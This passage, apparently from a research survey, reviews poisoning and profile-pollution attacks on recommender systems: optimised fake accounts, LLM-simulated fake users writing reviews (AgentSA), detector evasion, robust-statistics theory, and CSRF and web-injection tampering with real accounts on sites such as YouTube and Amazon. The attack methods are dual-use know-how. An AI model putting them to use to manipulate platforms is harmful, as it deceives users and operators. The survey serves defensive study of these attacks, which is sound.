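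A person's influence on the target item is the sum of the sizes of these effects over all of that person's ratings and everyone whose predictions those ratings affect. Fang and colleagues pick the 400 most influential people and optimise the fake accounts for them alone. They prove that their step-by-step selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible group influence. This bound is weaker than it could be, because they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so picking the 400 highest scores gives the best possible result. The proof does not establish whether that sum is a good estimate of the 400 people's combined influence.

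The tests used 88,639 Amazon digital music ratings from 8,844 users and 504,713 Yelp ratings from 11,534 users. Each fake account rated the target item and 20 others. In the main tests, the attacker knew every rating, the algorithm and its parameters. The table gives the share of genuine users whose top ten recommendations included the target when there were 0.5% as many fake accounts as genuine users.

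| Fake accounts optimised for | Amazon music | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| 400 random genuine users | 9.42% | 16.47% |
| All genuine users | 13.55% | 23.04% |
| The 400 most influential users | 15.21% | 22.62% |

These effects are large for the amount of data added. On Yelp, the attack used about 58 fake accounts and about 1,200 ratings, equal to 0.24% of the number of genuine ratings. The influence functions contribute less than the paper's title might suggest. Targeting influential users works clearly better than targeting random ones, but only slightly better than targeting all users, and on Yelp at this attack size it works no better than targeting all users.

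The attack remained effective when the attacker saw only the ratings closest to the target item in the network of users and items, and did not know the length of the model's vectors. It was weakened more by a detector, which Fang and colleagues trained on 800 fake accounts from the same attack and 800 genuine ones. They removed every account it flagged. On Yelp, the hit ratio fell from 54.3% to 39.7% with fake accounts at 3%, and from 22.6% to 4.7% with fake accounts at 0.5%. They conclude that the attack remains effective, which is fair for the larger attack, but the detector removed about four-fifths of the smaller attack's effect. A real operator might do worse, since few have 800 labelled examples of the attack they are facing.

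### A single fake account

Extra fake accounts cost money and attract attention, so an attacker has reason to use as few as possible. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang and Li, 2023) tests an attack that uses only one. The attacker can collect the users' ratings but knows nothing about the model.

The method treats the data as a network that links each user to the items they have rated. It describes each user by ten features, such as how far their ratings are from the average and how many bestsellers they have rated. The researchers hide these features for some genuine users and train a neural network to predict them. This neural network then generates features for a fake user. A second neural network learns from genuine users which features go with a large influence on the model, as measured by influence functions, and training steers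 the fake user towards those features.

The last step links the fake user to the target and other items, up to 50 in total. Most candidates are items that at least one real user has rated along with the target, because the system might plausibly recommend the target to people who like those items. The attacker also adds some popular items to disguise the fake user.

Huang and Li tested the attack on three small datasets, from Amazon's automotive and home-improvement departments and the music site Last.fm, with between 1,208 and 2,928 users each. They attacked seven kinds of recommender on each dataset, for a total of 21 combinations, and measured the hit ratio, which is the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included the target. With one account, their attack outperformed all six older attacks limited to one account in 19 of the 21 combinations. In 16, it achieved at least half the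 hit ratio of the best older attack with 50 accounts. For example, on the home-improvement data, one account put the target into the lists of 19.4% of users of an item-based recommender, compared with 4.2% for the best older attack with one account and 29.5% for the best with 50.

Results varied widely between recommenders. On the same home-improvement data, the single account reached only 0.7% with one matrix-factorisation model and 2.3% with LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the network of users and items. Some of the high figures are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a recommender without an attack. With one neural recommender, the hit ratio was 30.1% even when the single account was filled in at random. The target items may well have been in many lists before the attack, in which case part of the 48.1% that Huang and Li report for that recommender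 would not be due to their method.

One fake account among 1,208 users is 0.08% of the total, equivalent to about 800 accounts on a site with a million users. Huang and Li call the attack invisible in their title, but they ran their detection test on the version with 50 fake accounts because they reasoned that a single one would be too hard to find.

In the same comparison, older rule-of-thumb attacks sometimes worked best. With 50 accounts, a random or bandwagon attack was more effective than every method based on machine learning in 4 of the 21 combinations. The design of the fake profiles matters less once an attacker has many accounts relative to the size of the platform.

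### Promoting an easier item first

Some target items are so far from the intended audience's tastes that a few fake accounts cannot push them directly into anyone's list. *IndirectAD*, by Mao and colleagues, instead uses a "trigger item" that the same audience is more likely to accept. The attacker promotes the trigger item and has the fake accounts interact with both items, so that the system learns to associate them. In the toy shop, the tent was the trigger item for the lamp, but it needed no promotion because Dev and Ana already liked it.

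The attacker begins by training a substitute model on part of the platform's data. To find a trigger, they take each candidate item in turn, run a single round of poisoning in its favour against the substitute, and record how far the attack's loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger. They then create fake profiles that contain both the trigger and the target, and adjust the remaining interactions by gradient steps to reduce

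α · L_target + (1 − α) · L_trigger,

where the two losses measure how far each item is from the audience's lists and α sets the balance between them. After each step the attacker turns the result back into a valid set of clicks or purchases.

With fake accounts at 0.1% of users, the method put an Amazon book into the recommendation lists of about 1% of the intended audience, up from none, while the attack by Tang and colleagues had no effect under the same conditions. Much of this difference comes from the choice of trigger. When Mao and colleagues instead used the item that ranked highest with the audience relative to other users, the hit ratio was a third to two-thirds as large, depending on the recommender. Testing only the 500 most popular books as triggers, rather than all 20,679, cut the search from over three hours to about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the effect.

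The balance α made little difference, as the hit ratio stayed within about a tenth of its best value whether the attacker put most of the weight on the trigger or the target. This suggests that linking the two items contributes more to the attack than promoting the trigger, although Mao and colleagues present both as essential.

This indirect attack works best when the targeted users have similar histories. With one recommender, the hit ratio was nearly three times as high for such a group as for a random group, because no single item appeals to everyone in a random group.

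The link may also expose the attack. If all the fake profiles contain the same unusual pair of items, a defender can look for profiles with odd pairings. Mao and colleagues tried this with a simple detector, which they scored by how often it ranked a fake profile as more suspicious than a genuine one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It scored 0.72 when every fake profile contained the pair and 0.61 when only 30% did. Limiting the pair to 30% of fake profiles also cut the attack's effect on recommendations by nearly half.

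### Guessing at a hidden model

Both the trigger and the gradients depend on a surrogate, a model that the attacker has trained to imitate the platform's recommender. If the two models are similar, fake rows that work against the surrogate should also work against the recommender. To train a similar model, the attacker needs data and a reasonable guess at the kind of model the platform uses.

Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can get real users' data. Huang and Li think attackers can usually collect the ratings, whereas Gu and colleagues say outsiders rarely have access to records of users' interactions. Some attacks use only part of the data. Mao and colleagues built fake profiles from half of the users in each dataset and tested them on a model trained on all users. *Towards Robust Recommendation* describes RAPU, a bi-level attack from 2021 designed for limited training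 data.

Many attackers design their fake rows using WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation for clicks and purchases that gives recorded interactions more weight than blank cells. Xie and colleagues tested how well fake rows made with WRMF work on other recommenders. They used MovieLens 1M, kept only ratings of 5 as positive signals, and added 60 fake accounts, equal to 1% of genuine users. The attacker could see all the genuine data but not the recommender under attack. In the table, RevAdv is the attack by Tang and colleagues, and SharpAP is the addition proposed by Xie and colleagues. The figures are the share of genuine users with at least one of five target films in their top 20, so they are higher than hit ratios for a single target.

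| Recommender under attack | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same as the surrogate) | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% |

BPR learns by comparing an item the user chose with one they did not. SGL and SimGCL, like LightGCN, work on the network of users and items. RevAdv gained 1.3 percentage points on WRMF and between 0.3 and 0.7 on the others. Xie and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the fake rows fit the surrogate too closely. But relative to the level without an attack, RevAdv's gain was larger on SimGCL (34%) than on WRMF itself (21%).

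SharpAP adds a third level to the problem:

min over F, max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, of L_attack(θ* + Δ)

The attacker trains the surrogate to get θ*, as before, then shifts its parameters by a small amount Δ in the direction that hurts the attack most and improves the fake rows against this shifted model. Fake rows that still work after the worst small shift should depend less on the details of one surrogate. The extra step adds only about one gradient calculation per round. Compared with RevAdv alone, it raised the share of users who saw a target film by about 30% on BPR and LightGCN but only 5% on WRMF, as one would expect if it mainly helps with transfer. Too large a shift makes the attack worse because the shifted model no longer behaves like a trained recommender.

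Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the attack can do on the hidden model than on the surrogate. The proof assumes that the hidden model's parameters lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, which is hard to defend. Rotating all the user and item vectors of a matrix-factorisation model together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two models can make identical predictions with parameters that are far apart. The parameters of two different kinds of model are even less likely to be close. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SharpAP than the proof.

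An attack that transfers successfully can still have a small effect. On a set of Amazon book data with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, RevAdv with SharpAP raised the share of users who saw one of the five targets from 0.162% to 0.193% when the platform used WRMF. The attack used about 526 fake accounts to reach about 17 more people.

A more sophisticated surrogate does not always produce a better attack. When Xie and colleagues made the fake rows with LightGCN instead of WRMF, RevAdv did better against LightGCN but worse against WRMF, BPR and SGL. They suspect that the fake rows had adapted to peculiarities of how LightGCN passes information through the network. Mao and colleagues, whose profiles were also made with WRMF, had less trouble with transfer. The profiles sometimes worked better on two neural recommenders than on WRMF itself, which they attribute to all three models learning from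 the same pairings of items. An attack that plants one strong pairing may transfer more easily because it relies less on details that another model could miss.

An attacker could also vary the fake accounts' behaviour and learn from the recommendations the platform makes in response. Researchers have built such attacks with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Gu and colleagues object that attackers rarely get such regular feedback in practice.

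### Fake users simulated by language models

Optimised attacks need knowledge of the ratings to be effective, while rule-based attacks need little knowledge but produce profiles that detectors can easily recognise. One response has been to imitate genuine users more closely. Attacks such as AUSH use a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates ratings for templates taken from genuine profiles and a second learns to distinguish the results from real profiles. Both improve as they are trained against each other. But the attacker again needs data from real users, because the networks must be trained on many genuine profiles.

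Gu and colleagues' attack, AgentSA, uses a large language model to invent people who would want the target item. Because the model has already learned a lot about who buys what, the attack can start from little more than the item's title and category. The model describes the item and infers a person who would want it, including their age, occupation, interests and reviewing habits. A second query checks whether this person would like the item, and if not, the program starts again. The model then picks a varied subset from a larger pool of these people, because a group of near-identical users would stand out.

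Each simulated person then chooses items, rates them and writes reviews. To keep their behaviour consistent, they have a memory that supplies their most recent actions and those most relevant to the current item. The reviews help disguise the fake accounts, and they can also promote the target, because some recommenders use reviews as well as ratings. AgentSA rewrites its reviews of filler items to stress features that these items share with the target. In a system that compares texts, this links the target to items that people already like, much as the paired ratings did in the toy shop.

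Gu and colleagues report that AgentSA beat earlier low-knowledge attacks, both on recommenders that use only ratings and on those that also use reviews, and that advanced detectors had difficulty finding its accounts. This weakens the older assumption that an attacker without the ratings has to use crude profiles. The comparison was with other attacks that need little knowledge of the platform, such as the random and bandwagon attacks, so it does not show how AgentSA compares with attacks that use the ratings and a good surrogate. The simulated users still add data only to their own rows, but that data can include review text, which Lam and Riedl's bots never produced.

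## What an attacker loses by being able only to add data

The attacks described so far all leave real users' rows unchanged, so their results don't show how much more an attacker could achieve by editing those rows. Robust statistics, the study of how to draw sound conclusions from partly false data, can be used to compare attackers who add records with attackers who delete or replace them. How much an attacker loses by only adding data depends on the attacker's goal. In the small recommender example below, this restriction hinders promoting an item only a little but hinders demoting one a lot. General theorems also exist, but they assume independent data, and recommender data is not independent.

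### Adding, deleting and replacing

Additive contamination is the statistical counterpart of the add-only attacker. In the model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the data come from the mixture

(1 − η)·D + η·E,

where D is the genuine population, E is a source of false data that the attacker chooses, and η is the share of false data. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, also define an adaptive form, in which the attacker first sees the n genuine records and then adds up to nη/(1 − η) false ones. They note that security researchers commonly call this form "data poisoning", although the term often covers edits and deletions too.

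In subtractive contamination, the attacker deletes up to a share η of the genuine records and adds nothing. In strong contamination, also called nasty noise, the attacker sees all the records and replaces a share η of them with anything. An attacker who takes over genuine users' accounts and rewrites their histories is carrying out strong contamination.

The median, the middle value of a sorted list, shows how the three differ. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the median of 100 genuine values and can make 20 changes.

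| Change | Number of values | The median lies between the genuine values ranked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 and 51 |
| Add 20 very large values | 120 | 60 and 61 |
| Delete the 20 smallest values | 80 | 60 and 61 |
| Replace the 20 smallest with very large values | 100 | 70 and 71 |

Adding a value above the median moves the median up by half a rank, and so does deleting a value below it. Replacing a low value with a high one does both, so an attacker who can only add data needs 40 false values to match 20 replacements. If there are 100 genuine values and they follow a normal curve, 20 additions raise the median by about 0.25 standard deviations, and 20 replacements raise it by about 0.52.

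An attacker who can only add data can distort the mean almost as much as one who can alter existing data. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points out that replacing or adding a single value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes. Star ratings have a maximum, which limits the damage, but the two attacks still have similar effects. If 100 people have rated an item 2, adding twenty 5s raises its average to 2.5, and changing twenty of the 2s to 5s raises it to 2.6.

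### Promotion and demotion in a click-based recommender

The next two examples use invented numbers for illustration. In both, an item-based recommender records only whether someone used an item. The cosine similarity of two items is then the number of people who used both, divided by the square root of the product of the two items' user counts.

For promotion, suppose that 100 people have used item A, four have used the target T, and nobody has used both. The attacker wants A's users to see T. Twenty fake accounts that use both items raise the similarity from 0 to

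20 / √(120 × 24) = 0.373.

If the attacker could instead insert T into the histories of 20 genuine users of A, the similarity would be

20 / √(100 × 24) = 0.408.

The fake accounts do slightly worse only because they also add to A's user count. Five more of them would close the gap.

Suppose an attacker wants to demote item B so that users of item A stop seeing it. A and B have 100 users each and share 60 of them, which gives a similarity of 0.6. Deleting B from the histories of 20 shared users lowers the similarity to 40 / √(100 × 80) = 0.447. An add-only attacker cannot reduce the number of shared users, so they can lower the similarity only by adding accounts that use one item but not the other. With 20 fake accounts, the lowest similarity they can reach is 60 / 110 = 0.545, by having ten use only A and ten use only B. Reaching 0.447 takes 69 fake accounts, compared with 20 deletions,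 and this gap widens as the target similarity falls.

| Similarity the attacker wants | Deletions from shared users' histories | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.447 | 20 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 200 |
| 0 | 60 | No number is enough |

An add-only attacker can also get B off the list without breaking the link, by promoting other items past it, as Fang and colleagues do. Suppose twenty obscure items have four users each, none of whom has used A. If 40 fake accounts each use A and all twenty items, the similarity of each of these items to A rises to 0.510, while B's falls to 0.507. Someone who has used only A would no longer see B in a top-twenty list. This takes fewer resources than the direct route, but it leaves 40 accounts with the same 21 items, which a detector could easily spot. B also stays close behind, so it could return to the list if the operator removed even one of the twenty items.

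### When an added record can cancel a genuine one

Demotion is hard in this example because fake accounts in a click-based system cannot record the opposite of what the genuine users did. Suppose the platform also records dislikes, as −1, and the 100 users of each item all liked it. Twenty fake accounts that like A and dislike B now reduce the numerator, and the similarity falls from 0.6 to (60 − 20) / 120 = 0.333, which is lower than the 0.447 that 20 deletions achieve. An attacker who can edit histories would still do better by turning 20 shared users' likes of B into dislikes, for a similarity of (40 − 20) / 100 = 0.2. But 34 fake accounts can match that, so the add-only attacker needs less than twice as many accounts, compared with more than three times as many when the platform records only clicks.

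A similar factor of two appears in the theory of classifiers. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare an attacker who may corrupt a random share of the training examples ("malicious" noise) with one who sees all the examples and chooses which to corrupt ("nasty" noise). Malicious noise closely resembles additive contamination, because in both cases the attacker cannot choose which genuine examples to destroy.

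For learning algorithms that ignore contradictions, being able to choose which examples to corrupt, rather than having them picked at random, helps an attacker by at most about a factor of two. An algorithm ignores contradictions if adding the same example twice, once with each label, does not change what it learns. If such an algorithm can tolerate a random share η of corrupted examples, an efficient learner exists that can tolerate a chosen share of just under η/2. Intuitively, an attacker can cancel a genuine example by adding its contradiction and then add a false example, so two additions have the effect of one replacement. The click-based recommender has no such contradictions, and in the version with dislikes the cancellation is only partial, because the fake accounts still increase the items' user counts.

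Outside this class, the answer depends on whether the distribution of inputs is fixed in advance. If the learner must handle any distribution, a problem that an efficient algorithm can solve under malicious noise is also efficiently solvable under nasty noise at the same rate, but with higher error. With 10% of the examples corrupted, the lowest error that a deterministic rule can guarantee is about 11% under malicious noise and 20% under nasty noise. If the distribution is fixed in advance, then for any number r, there are problems that an efficient algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient algorithm can solve under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. This last result assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

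### What deletion can destroy

*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence that deletion matters. It studies how to estimate an unknown population from a sample, given a list of the populations it might be. The list is called learnable if some method, given enough data, can get as close as desired to the true population, whichever one on the list it is.

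A learnable list provably remains learnable when an attacker only adds false data, up to an error proportional to the share of false data. The proof uses a method that makes an estimate from every subset of a suitable size, at least one of which contains no false records, and then selects the best estimate. Trying so many subsets would take far too long for the method to be a usable defence.

An attacker who can delete data can make a learnable problem unlearnable. Ben-David and colleagues show this with a list of populations that no finite sample is enough to tell apart. They give each population a tag, a special value that appears in a small share of its records and identifies it. The tags make the list learnable, but an attacker who deletes the tagged records makes it unlearnable again. An attacker who can only add records may plant false tags but cannot remove the true one.

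This construction is artificial, and in simpler tasks the three kinds of attacker are much closer in strength. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) considers a test that must decide which of two known populations produced the data, and measures an attacker's strength by the number of records the test then needs. Up to a constant factor in that number, an attacker who can add a share 2η is at least as strong as one who can replace a share η, just as 40 additions matched 20 replacements for the median. Adding and deleting are nearly equal in strength. The test chooses between only two candidates, so there is no long list on which a single tag could decide the answer.

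A tiny increase in the attacker's share of the data can greatly increase the number of records a test needs, as Vallinayagam and colleagues found for some pairs of populations. A test designed for a slightly smaller share than the attacker's can fail completely, however much data it has. This matters because a platform's operator does not know exactly how many of its accounts are fake.

### What the attacker gains by seeing the data first

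An oblivious attacker must choose the false data, or the rule for producing it, before seeing the genuine records, while an adaptive attacker sees them first. Both may know the learning algorithm and the population. In recommender research, the attacker in Fang and colleagues' work is adaptive because it reads every rating. The attacker in Lam and Riedl's work knew only broad statistics, so it is closer to oblivious.

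A deliberately fragile method shows how much it can matter whether an attacker sees the data before adding to it. Suppose the data are coin flips, and the method outputs "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adaptive attacker who sees 5,037 heads in 10,000 flips adds 63 more and gets a "yes". An oblivious attacker, who doesn't see the flips, cannot know how many heads to add. The remedy is to collect a larger sample and run the method on a random part of it. The adaptive attacker can still control the total number of heads, but not how many end up in the random part.

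Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that this remedy, called subsampling, works for any algorithm if the attacker can only add data. Whatever an algorithm achieves against an oblivious attacker, the same algorithm with subsampling achieves against an adaptive one. They left deletion as an open problem. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a paper whose first version dates from 2024, extended the result to deletion, replacement and every other kind of corruption that they could describe by a cost for each change. If the original algorithm uses n records, the larger sample needs at most about

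m = O(n⁴ (ln k)² / τ⁴)

records. Here τ is the largest allowed difference in the probability of any outcome, and k is the largest number of options the attacker has for a single record. For deletion k is 2, because the attacker either keeps a record or removes it.

Other results seem to contradict this equivalence. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, studied a test of whether the mean of normally distributed data in d dimensions is zero or at least a distance α from zero. Against an adaptive attacker, the test needs about

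max(√d/α², dη²/α⁴)

records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Against an oblivious attacker, when d is very large compared with 1/α and 1/η, it needs only about dη³/α⁴. With 1% false data, the adaptive attacker therefore forces the test to use about 100 times as many records. This remains true if the adaptive attacker can only add data. An adaptive attacker sees in which direction the genuine points happen to lean and can line up the false points with it or against it. False points chosen in advance will be almost at right angles to that direction, because in many dimensions nearly all directions are.

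Blanc and Valiant give an even simpler example, in which the attacker deletes data. Suppose each record is drawn at random from a set of equally likely values, and the task is to estimate the size of the set. Repeated values help because they are rarer when the set is larger. In 10,000 draws from a million values, we expect about 50 repeats. An adaptive attacker, who can see the data, can make the set look far larger by deleting only those 50 records, or 0.5% of the data. An oblivious attacker does not know which draws will repeat. Estimating the size of a set of N values takes about √N records against the oblivious attacker and about N against the adaptive one.

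Both findings are compatible with the equivalence, because "equivalent" here allows a polynomial increase in the sample size. The formula allows the sample to grow roughly with the fourth power of n, and Canonne and colleagues' gap corresponds to growth from n to n^(4/3). These differences are small to a theorist but large to a platform, since growth to n^(4/3) would turn a million users into 100 million.

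*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) describes a list of populations that is learnable when an oblivious attacker adds data, but not when an adaptive attacker does, however large the sample. The adaptive attacker adds telltale records to a sample from one population, where a deletion attack would remove such records from another population's sample, until the two are indistinguishable. Adaptive adding can therefore achieve some of what deletion achieves. This does not contradict Blanc and Valiant either, because the populations have no limit on the number of possible values, so k is infinite for an attacker who adds data and the formula gives no finite sample size.

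Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping a platform's data secret would be a partial defence, since it would force the attacker to be oblivious. Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data are not much more robust than public data. The two groups differ mostly on whether a polynomial factor counts as a large difference. Canonne and colleagues also report that this gap disappears for some tasks, such as estimating a mean instead of testing it, and probably for mean tests that run in a reasonable time.

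### Why the theorems do not carry over to recommenders

All of these theorems assume that the genuine records are independent draws from one population. A shop's interactions are not independent, because someone who buys a tent is more likely to buy a stove. Treating each person's whole row as one record deals with this dependence, but the rows still depend on one another, since the shop shows Dev what Ana and Ben chose and then records whether he clicks on it. If fake accounts change what the shop shows Dev, they can also change what he clicks on next week. An attacker who can only add data can therefore affect future genuine rows without editing them, which cannot happen in the statistical models.

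Even if the rows were independent, the required sample would be too large for the theorem to be useful in practice. On MovieLens 100K, each row has 1,682 cells with six possible entries, so the number of possible rows for a fake account, k, is 6^1682, and ln k is about 3,014. For a recommender that learns from 943 users, with τ at 0.1, Blanc and Valiant's formula gives a sample of about 7 × 10²² users before the unknown constant factor. The formula is only an upper limit, so the true requirement may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show that a real platform has enough users.

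Subsampling is also poorly suited to recommenders, because a matrix-factorisation system that leaves out a customer's row has no vector for that customer. It must compute one separately before it can recommend anything to them. This problem doesn't arise in statistical estimation, where a statistician can leave out most of the sample and still get the estimate they wanted.

The statistical guarantees also typically limit the error in an estimate of the whole population, which can still allow a large relative error for the single item a promoter cares about. Suppose a method estimates every event's probability to within one percentage point. If 4 of 100,000 genuine users have used the item, the estimate could be as high as 1,004 in 100,000, or 251 times the true figure, without violating the guarantee.

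Most of the theorems are about what some algorithm could achieve, while a platform runs a particular one. In the demotion example, the attacker needed 69 fake accounts to break a link in one similarity formula, and a different formula would require a different number. The theorems also usually let the attacker replace a whole record, but someone who plants a few clicks in Dev's history leaves the rest of his row unchanged. Blanc and Valiant's framework could represent such small edits by assigning infinite cost to every other change, but their proof would still need the rows to be independent.

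Proofs designed for recommenders avoid some of these problems. In *PORE*, for example, Jia and colleagues start from a given matrix and count the rows added to it, so they need no assumptions about how the genuine users made their choices.

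## Attacks that do change real users' records

A few research groups have altered real users' records, an attack called profile pollution, some on working websites and some on public datasets. The website experiments show that an attacker can sometimes write to a stranger's record without a password. They give much less support to the assumption behind CREAT, a 2025 attack, that an attacker can rewrite a tenth of a platform's user histories.

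### Requests the visitor never meant to send

Cross-site request forgery works because a browser may attach a person's login data to a request even when a page on an unrelated site triggered it. Xing, Meng and colleagues tested the method on YouTube, Google and Amazon in *Take This Personally* (2013).

YouTube based its recommendations partly on which videos people tended to watch one after another. For each of 100 popular channels, the researchers planted views of related videos in a new account's history, then played 114 test videos. Every time, videos from the chosen channel filled both of YouTube's slots for personal recommendations.

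New accounts are easy to attack because they have no real history to offset the planted one. Xing and colleagues therefore recruited 22 volunteers with long viewing histories and tried to promote a channel with 3,552 subscribers. Fourteen of them (64%) saw at least one target video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. Ten volunteers let the researchers examine their accounts more closely. The attack tended to work less well on accounts with longer histories, but it still succeeded almost 80% of the time on one with nearly 3,500 past views.

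On Google, the researchers planted searches to push chosen pages up the results. Their short-term attack exploited the influence of recent searches on the next few results. It improved the position of 371 of the 846 pages that had started on the first page (44%) and moved 358 of 1,290 lower-ranked pages onto it (28%). A longer-lasting attack, which worked through the whole search history, succeeded in 17% and under 1% of cases, respectively. These figures are generous because the researchers tried up to 25 sets of search terms for each page and counted a success if any set worked. On ten volunteers' accounts, 97% of the successful short-term attacks still worked, as did 78% of the longer-lasting ones.

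On Amazon, planted views and searches put about 78% of 3,200 bestselling products into the recommendations on a new visitor's home page. Obscure products were harder to promote.

These histories are not equally useful for poisoning a model. The short-term effect on Google lasted at most ten minutes or four searches. Amazon's recommendations drew on cookies, small files in the visitor's browser, so changing the cookies did not necessarily change Amazon's training data. The YouTube views are the most likely of the three to have been used in training, because YouTube stored them with the account and learned from what people watched in succession. But Xing and colleagues measured only what the altered accounts were shown, not whether the planted views changed other users' recommendations.

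### Tampering with pages on their way to the reader

*Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows how someone who controls a Wi-Fi hotspot, a router or a proxy server can alter an unencrypted web page on its way to the reader. The altered page makes the reader's browser visit chosen items on another site in the background, even if that site encrypts its own pages. The researchers built the tampering system on all three kinds of device. For ethical reasons, they polluted histories only through a private router and only in a few accounts they had created, and they imitated the other attacks with automated visits.

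Most of the tests used pairs of items. For a week or more, a program repeatedly visited both items in the same session to make the site recommend one beside the other. Tests with anonymous visits succeeded if the recommendation appeared for everybody, while in tests with a logged-in account it only had to appear for that account.

| Site | Pairs linked for everybody | Pairs linked for the account used |
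|---|---|---|
| 360 App Market | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average, over nine accounts |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The results for all users are the better evidence of data poisoning, because the visits changed what the site had learned about the items themselves. Success rates for these results varied widely between sites, with 82% on a Chinese app store and 0% on Yelp. The researchers checked that no pair was already linked at the start, but they report no comparison group of untouched pairs, so some of the links could have appeared without an attack.

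Zhang and colleagues also planted views to change what appeared on accounts' home pages. On YouTube, this worked better on five accounts whose histories the researchers had cleared than on four with their histories intact, which fits the pattern among Xing's volunteers. On Taobao, none of the 50 target products appeared. The researchers concluded that Taobao used that part of the page for products that Taobao itself wanted to promote.

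One of their tests bears more on the add-only limit than on pollution. They had nine accounts comment on and "like" both videos in each of 100 pairs, to imitate an attacker who posts on victims' behalf. Fifteen of the pairs became linked for all users, more than twice as many as with anonymous viewing. The researchers present this as a danger of forged requests, but they had opened the nine accounts themselves, so under the formal definition it was an add-only attack with nine fake accounts.

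Both studies used only the researchers' own accounts and those of volunteers. This was the right choice ethically, so neither measured how many unsuspecting people an attacker could reach.

It is also unclear whether the weaknesses still exist. Xing and colleagues called their own attacks fragile, because a site can stop forged requests by accepting only those that carry a token from one of its own pages. But the site can then no longer collect data on what people do elsewhere on the web. Zhang and colleagues wrote that encryption makes tampering with a page "hardly possible", and that its use was growing but still fairly low across the internet. Each site that has adopted it since is one fewer that attackers can tamper with. The later studies described below use public datasets and do not repeat the tests on live sites, so they do not give a current success rate.

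### One person's list or everybody's

Much of the later research concerns sequential recommenders, which treat a history as an ordered list and predict the next item. Changing the end of someone's list can change the prediction at once, without any retraining. Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, write the attacker's problem as

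z* = argmax_z E_t( f([x; z]) ),

where x is the person's real history, z the items added to the end, f the trained recommender and E_t the exposure of the target item t. Since f stays fixed, the attack affects only the person whose history is x. The attacker designs z on a surrogate, which they train by sending the platform invented histories and recording the recommendations that come back.

The same paper includes a poisoning attack on these recommenders, in which the attacker adds fake accounts equal to about 1% of users and the platform retrains. In the pollution attack, the attacker adds ten films to every user's history in MovieLens 1M and two products to every history in an Amazon beauty dataset. The table gives the average score across users for targets of medium popularity. A target scores 1 if it comes first in a user's list, 1/log₂(rank + 1) if it comes lower in the top ten, and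 0 otherwise. NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec are three neural recommenders.

| Data and recommender | No attack | Every history polluted | 1% fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, NARM | 0.037 | 0.902 | 0.053 |
| Films, SASRec | 0.034 | 0.876 | 0.067 |
| Films, BERT4Rec | 0.036 | 0.901 | 0.048 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.217 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.030 | 0.556 | 0.309 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.027 | 0.105 | 0.135 |

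Pollution was much more effective on the film data, but on the beauty data the fake accounts did better against two of the three recommenders. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the fake accounts promoted groups of items while pollution promoted one at a time. In both cases the target competed with only 100 randomly chosen items instead of the full catalogue, which makes it easier to score highly.

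The polluting attacker also had far more access. On the film data, it wrote to all 6,040 real users' histories, while the poisoning attacker opened 60 accounts.

A year later, Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, let the attacker replace items anywhere in a history. The attacker looks for an altered history x′ that minimises

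L(f(x′), t), with at most z positions changed and every new item at least τ similar to the old one,

where L is small when the recommender gives the target t a high probability. The limits keep the altered history close to the real one. The recommender is still fixed, so this too changes one person's list at a time. The researchers also trained recommenders on slightly altered histories to make them less sensitive, and report that this reduced the attack's effect on performance by more than half.

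Attacks of this type are still appearing. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds items to the end of a user's history, as the 2021 attack does, but prefers items that often occur with the target so that the additions look natural. In all three studies, the attacker breaks the rule against altering genuine records but does not poison any training data, at least until the platform next retrains on the altered histories.

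### CREAT: a few replacements in a tenth of all histories

CREAT changes real histories before training, so it is a data poisoning attack that breaks the add-only rule outright. Su, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Potent but Stealthy*, start with a set D of genuine training sequences. The attacker selects a subset S and replaces a few items in each of its sequences with the target item, which gives the altered subset S′. The platform then trains on the result:

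θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ L(s; θ), summed over all sequences s in (D \ S) ∪ S′.

The attacker chooses S′ to maximise the target's average exposure under θ̂. This is the same two-level problem that a fake-account attacker faces, except that the altered sequences replace real ones instead of being added to them.

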